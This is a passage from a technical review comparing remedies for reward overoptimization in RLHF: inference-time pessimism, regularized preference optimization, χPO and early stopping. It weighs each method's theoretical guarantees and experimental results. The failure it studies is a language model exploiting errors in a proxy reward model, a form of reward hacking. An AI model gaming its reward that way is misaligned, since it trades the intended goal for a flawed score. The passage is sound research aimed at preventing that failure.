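| Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

Pessimism turned four losses into small gains with the smallest reward model, but it lowered accuracy every time with the largest. The drop for Mistral 7B is far too large to be noise.

The other tasks show a similar split. Across all 44 combinations of task, base model and reward model, pessimism had the higher average in 28, best-of-N in 15, and one was a tie. Pessimism was ahead in 20 of the 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models, but best-of-N was ahead in 14 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the individual differences are smaller than their standard errors.

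These comparisons also give pessimism an advantage, because Huang, Block and colleagues used the best λ for each combination but kept N fixed at 8,192. They report that the two methods performed similarly when N was also tuned.

Huang, Block and colleagues have an explanation for the tie that fits their theory. The theory compares each response's probability under the comparison policy with its probability under the reference policy, and best-of-N is worse than pessimism only if the largest ratio between the two is much greater than the average. If answers are simply right or wrong, the natural comparison policy keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions. When a fraction p of the reference policy's answers are correct, each correct answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so the largest ratio equals the average. The theory then predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N does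 nearly as well as any method. This also means that the experiments couldn't test whether pessimism has the advantage that the theory predicts. The researchers suggest grading whole proofs instead of final answers, which might test it.

The one test on a task without a right answer used 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses. The results were too noisy to show a difference between the methods.

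In the sensitivity tests on Mistral 7B, λ was easier to choose than N because a range of values reduced overoptimization, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning. When the algorithm rejected all its draws, it fell back on best-of-N, which caused a separate dip in accuracy when λ was small.

### Adding a supervised loss

A third remedy, from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), chooses the policy that does best when an adversary picks the reward model. The adversary picks one that gives the policy's responses low rewards, subject to a penalty for fitting the preference data badly. It can therefore sharply lower the rewards of responses that nobody compared, but only slightly lower the rewards of responses that the data cover well.

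This two-player problem would be hard to solve directly for a language model. Liu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, one can swap the order and choose the reward model first. The best policy then has the tilted form, and substituting it gives the DPO loss plus a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate a set of baseline responses. They call this *regularized preference optimization* (RPO). In practice, the baseline responses can be the preferred ones in the dataset.

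Their example has three responses, a, b and c, with gold rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beats b. Any policy that never gives b minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives c half the time. The supervised loss breaks the tie by rewarding a high probability for a, so RPO always gives a.

Liu and colleagues prove that regret against any well-covered policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also trained two series of 7B-scale Zephyr chat models and report that RPO beat DPO on the training distribution and two chat benchmarks, and that the probability of preferred responses fell less with RPO than with DPO.

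Huang, Zhan and colleagues object to the swap. It's valid if the class of reward models is convex, meaning that the average of any two models in the class also belongs to it, but neural networks don't have this property. Their counterexample resembles their earlier one with two rare responses. Two reward models disagree about which of these responses is good but fit the data equally well. The policies they lead to also have the same supervised loss, so RPO has no basis for choosing between them. If it chooses the wrong one, it loses at least 1/16 of a point when λ is below 1/(2 log n).

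For larger λ, their proof is weaker than it sounds, because it guarantees a loss of only log 2/(16 log n), which is 0.006 for 1,000 comparisons. Ignoring constants, χPO's rate is 1/√n, which is 0.03 for the same number of comparisons and doesn't fall below the guaranteed loss until n reaches about 65,000.

RPO improved neural networks, although its proof doesn't apply to them. Liu and colleagues also mention two earlier methods that added similar supervised terms without this theory. RPO's success therefore does little to confirm the theory's account of what causes overoptimization, since people had arrived at nearly the same remedy without it.

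### Stopping early as a rival explanation

Comparing χPO with DPO at the same λ doesn't show whether χPO does better for the reason the coverage account gives or because it has an effect like early stopping. At the same λ, χPO's penalty contains all of DPO's plus a chi-squared term, so χPO should stay closer to the reference policy, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues measured a much lower KL divergence for it. They take this as a sign of a better trade-off, but we would also expect χPO to have a lower KL divergence and a higher win rate if DPO had gone past the point where its own win rate peaks.

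Their earlier example with 1,000 preference pairs, in which the reward model overrates a rare bad response, allows an exact check. The table compares the optimum under χPO's penalty with the tilted policy, first at the same λ and then at the same KL divergence:

| λ for χPO | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, χPO | Tilted policy, same λ | Tilted policy, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
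| 0.005 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.0005 | 3.4 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

At equal λ, the new penalty appears to fix overoptimization almost entirely because it keeps the policy closer to where it started. At equal KL divergence, its advantage is at most 0.03 and disappears once the policy has moved 3.4 nats.

The summarisation results are compatible with the same reading. The best win rates in the table are 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference well within the noise. DPO reached 55.8% after one pass through the data, and its curve during training peaked at around half a pass. Stopping DPO at the right moment would have lost little or nothing compared with using χPO.

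Inference-time pessimism is even more closely connected to early stopping. Huang, Block and colleagues show in their plots that raising λ makes the algorithm examine fewer responses before it accepts one, and lowering N has the same effect. Best-of-N with a tuned N performs equally well, which suggests that, on these tasks, it hardly matters whether λ or N limits the number of responses.

Best-of-N, the tilted policy and the chi-squared optimum all reweight the reference policy's responses by a nondecreasing function of the proxy reward. Two responses with the same score are therefore reweighted equally, however rare or unfamiliar one of them is. The methods limit the weight on high-scoring responses in general, without singling out the ones that the reward model misjudges. Any such weighting is equivalent to choosing a top fraction of the proxy's ranking at random, then picking a response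 at random from that fraction. So on a given prompt, none of the three can do better than picking at random from the best fixed top fraction.

In the earlier length example, the chi-squared optimum gets at most 0.2 points more gold reward than a tilted policy with the same average proxy reward. The tilted policy's gold reward peaks at 2.5. With either policy, gold reward still falls if λ becomes too small.

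A comparison at matched KL divergence or matched proxy reward could rule out early stopping as the explanation, but neither paper by Huang and colleagues reports one. Gao and colleagues made this comparison for the ordinary KL penalty and found no gain in gold reward at a given KL divergence. For the chi-squared penalty, the comparison would take little compute, because Huang, Block and colleagues have already generated about 20,000 responses to each question and know which are correct. They could reweight these responses to follow the tilted policy or the chi-squared optimum, adjust λ until the two had the same KL divergence, and compare the accuracies.

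The remedies are still useful, because a developer who can't measure gold reward doesn't know when to stop and benefits from a method that tolerates a badly chosen setting. With a weak penalty, DPO's win rate was 0.5% after four passes, a serious failure that χPO avoided. This is evidence that χPO is robust, but many explanations of the decline would predict that.

A remedy that changes the data gives better evidence for a coverage account than one that restrains the policy. In the experiments on iterated RLHF described earlier, the collapse disappeared when the reward model was trained on comparisons of the latest policy's responses, even with no more data than before. Early stopping can't easily explain this result. The result suggests that the harmful errors occur where there are few comparisons, but it doesn't show that the errors are as large as the worst-case bounds allow.

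### Which errors the guarantees cover

Even a clear improvement at matched KL divergence might reveal little about misspecification. The guarantee for χPO assumes that the policy class contains the optimum for the gold reward, which is equivalent to assuming that some reward model in the class is exactly right. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption about their reward models. In both theories, all the error comes from limited data. If these methods work as their proofs describe, their success supports the view that rewards are badly estimated for poorly covered responses, but it doesn't show what happens when no available reward model is correct.

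Inference-time pessimism doesn't need this assumption. Its theorem takes the reward model as given and depends only on the model's mean squared error, whatever the source of that error. The guarantee therefore applies more widely, but we can't infer from the method's success which kind of error it has dealt with.

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, don't assume a correct reward model either. Their lower bound, given earlier, needs only the correlation ρ between proxy and gold reward. One can rewrite it in terms of a second correlation, k, between the proxy reward and the density ratio π/π_ref:

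gain in gold ≥ √(C − 1) · ( k − √(1 − ρ²) ) / ρ.

The guaranteed gain is positive as long as k exceeds √(1 − ρ²). A strong chi-squared penalty makes the density ratio a linear function of the proxy reward, so k reaches its maximum of 1, while k is lower when the penalty is weak. The bound therefore supports the same kind of penalty as the coverage theory, from a different starting point.

The length example shows how cautious this advice is. Its reward model is misspecified, but the model's correlation with gold reward is still 0.93. For best-of-N, the guaranteed gain is largest at N = 12 and falls to zero at about N = 90, while the actual gold reward peaks near N = 3,000. A developer who chose N = 12 would avoid the decline and gain 1.9 points, compared with about 2.7 at the peak. The guarantee holds here despite the misspecification, but following it means stopping long before the errors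 start to lower gold reward.

The model of human choice can also be misspecified. The Bradley–Terry model rules out circular preferences, in which people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Without that restriction there may be no best response, so theorists look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy is no longer enough to guarantee learning one. They construct two problems in which the reference policy covers it well, with a density ratio of at most 2, yet every algorithm fails by a fixed amount on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has. An iterative version of χPO recovers a guarantee, but only if the data also cover good replies to whatever policy the algorithm produces. Pessimism about rare responses is a remedy for missing data, but it cannot ensure success here because the reference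 policy never supplies the comparisons needed to tell the two problems apart.
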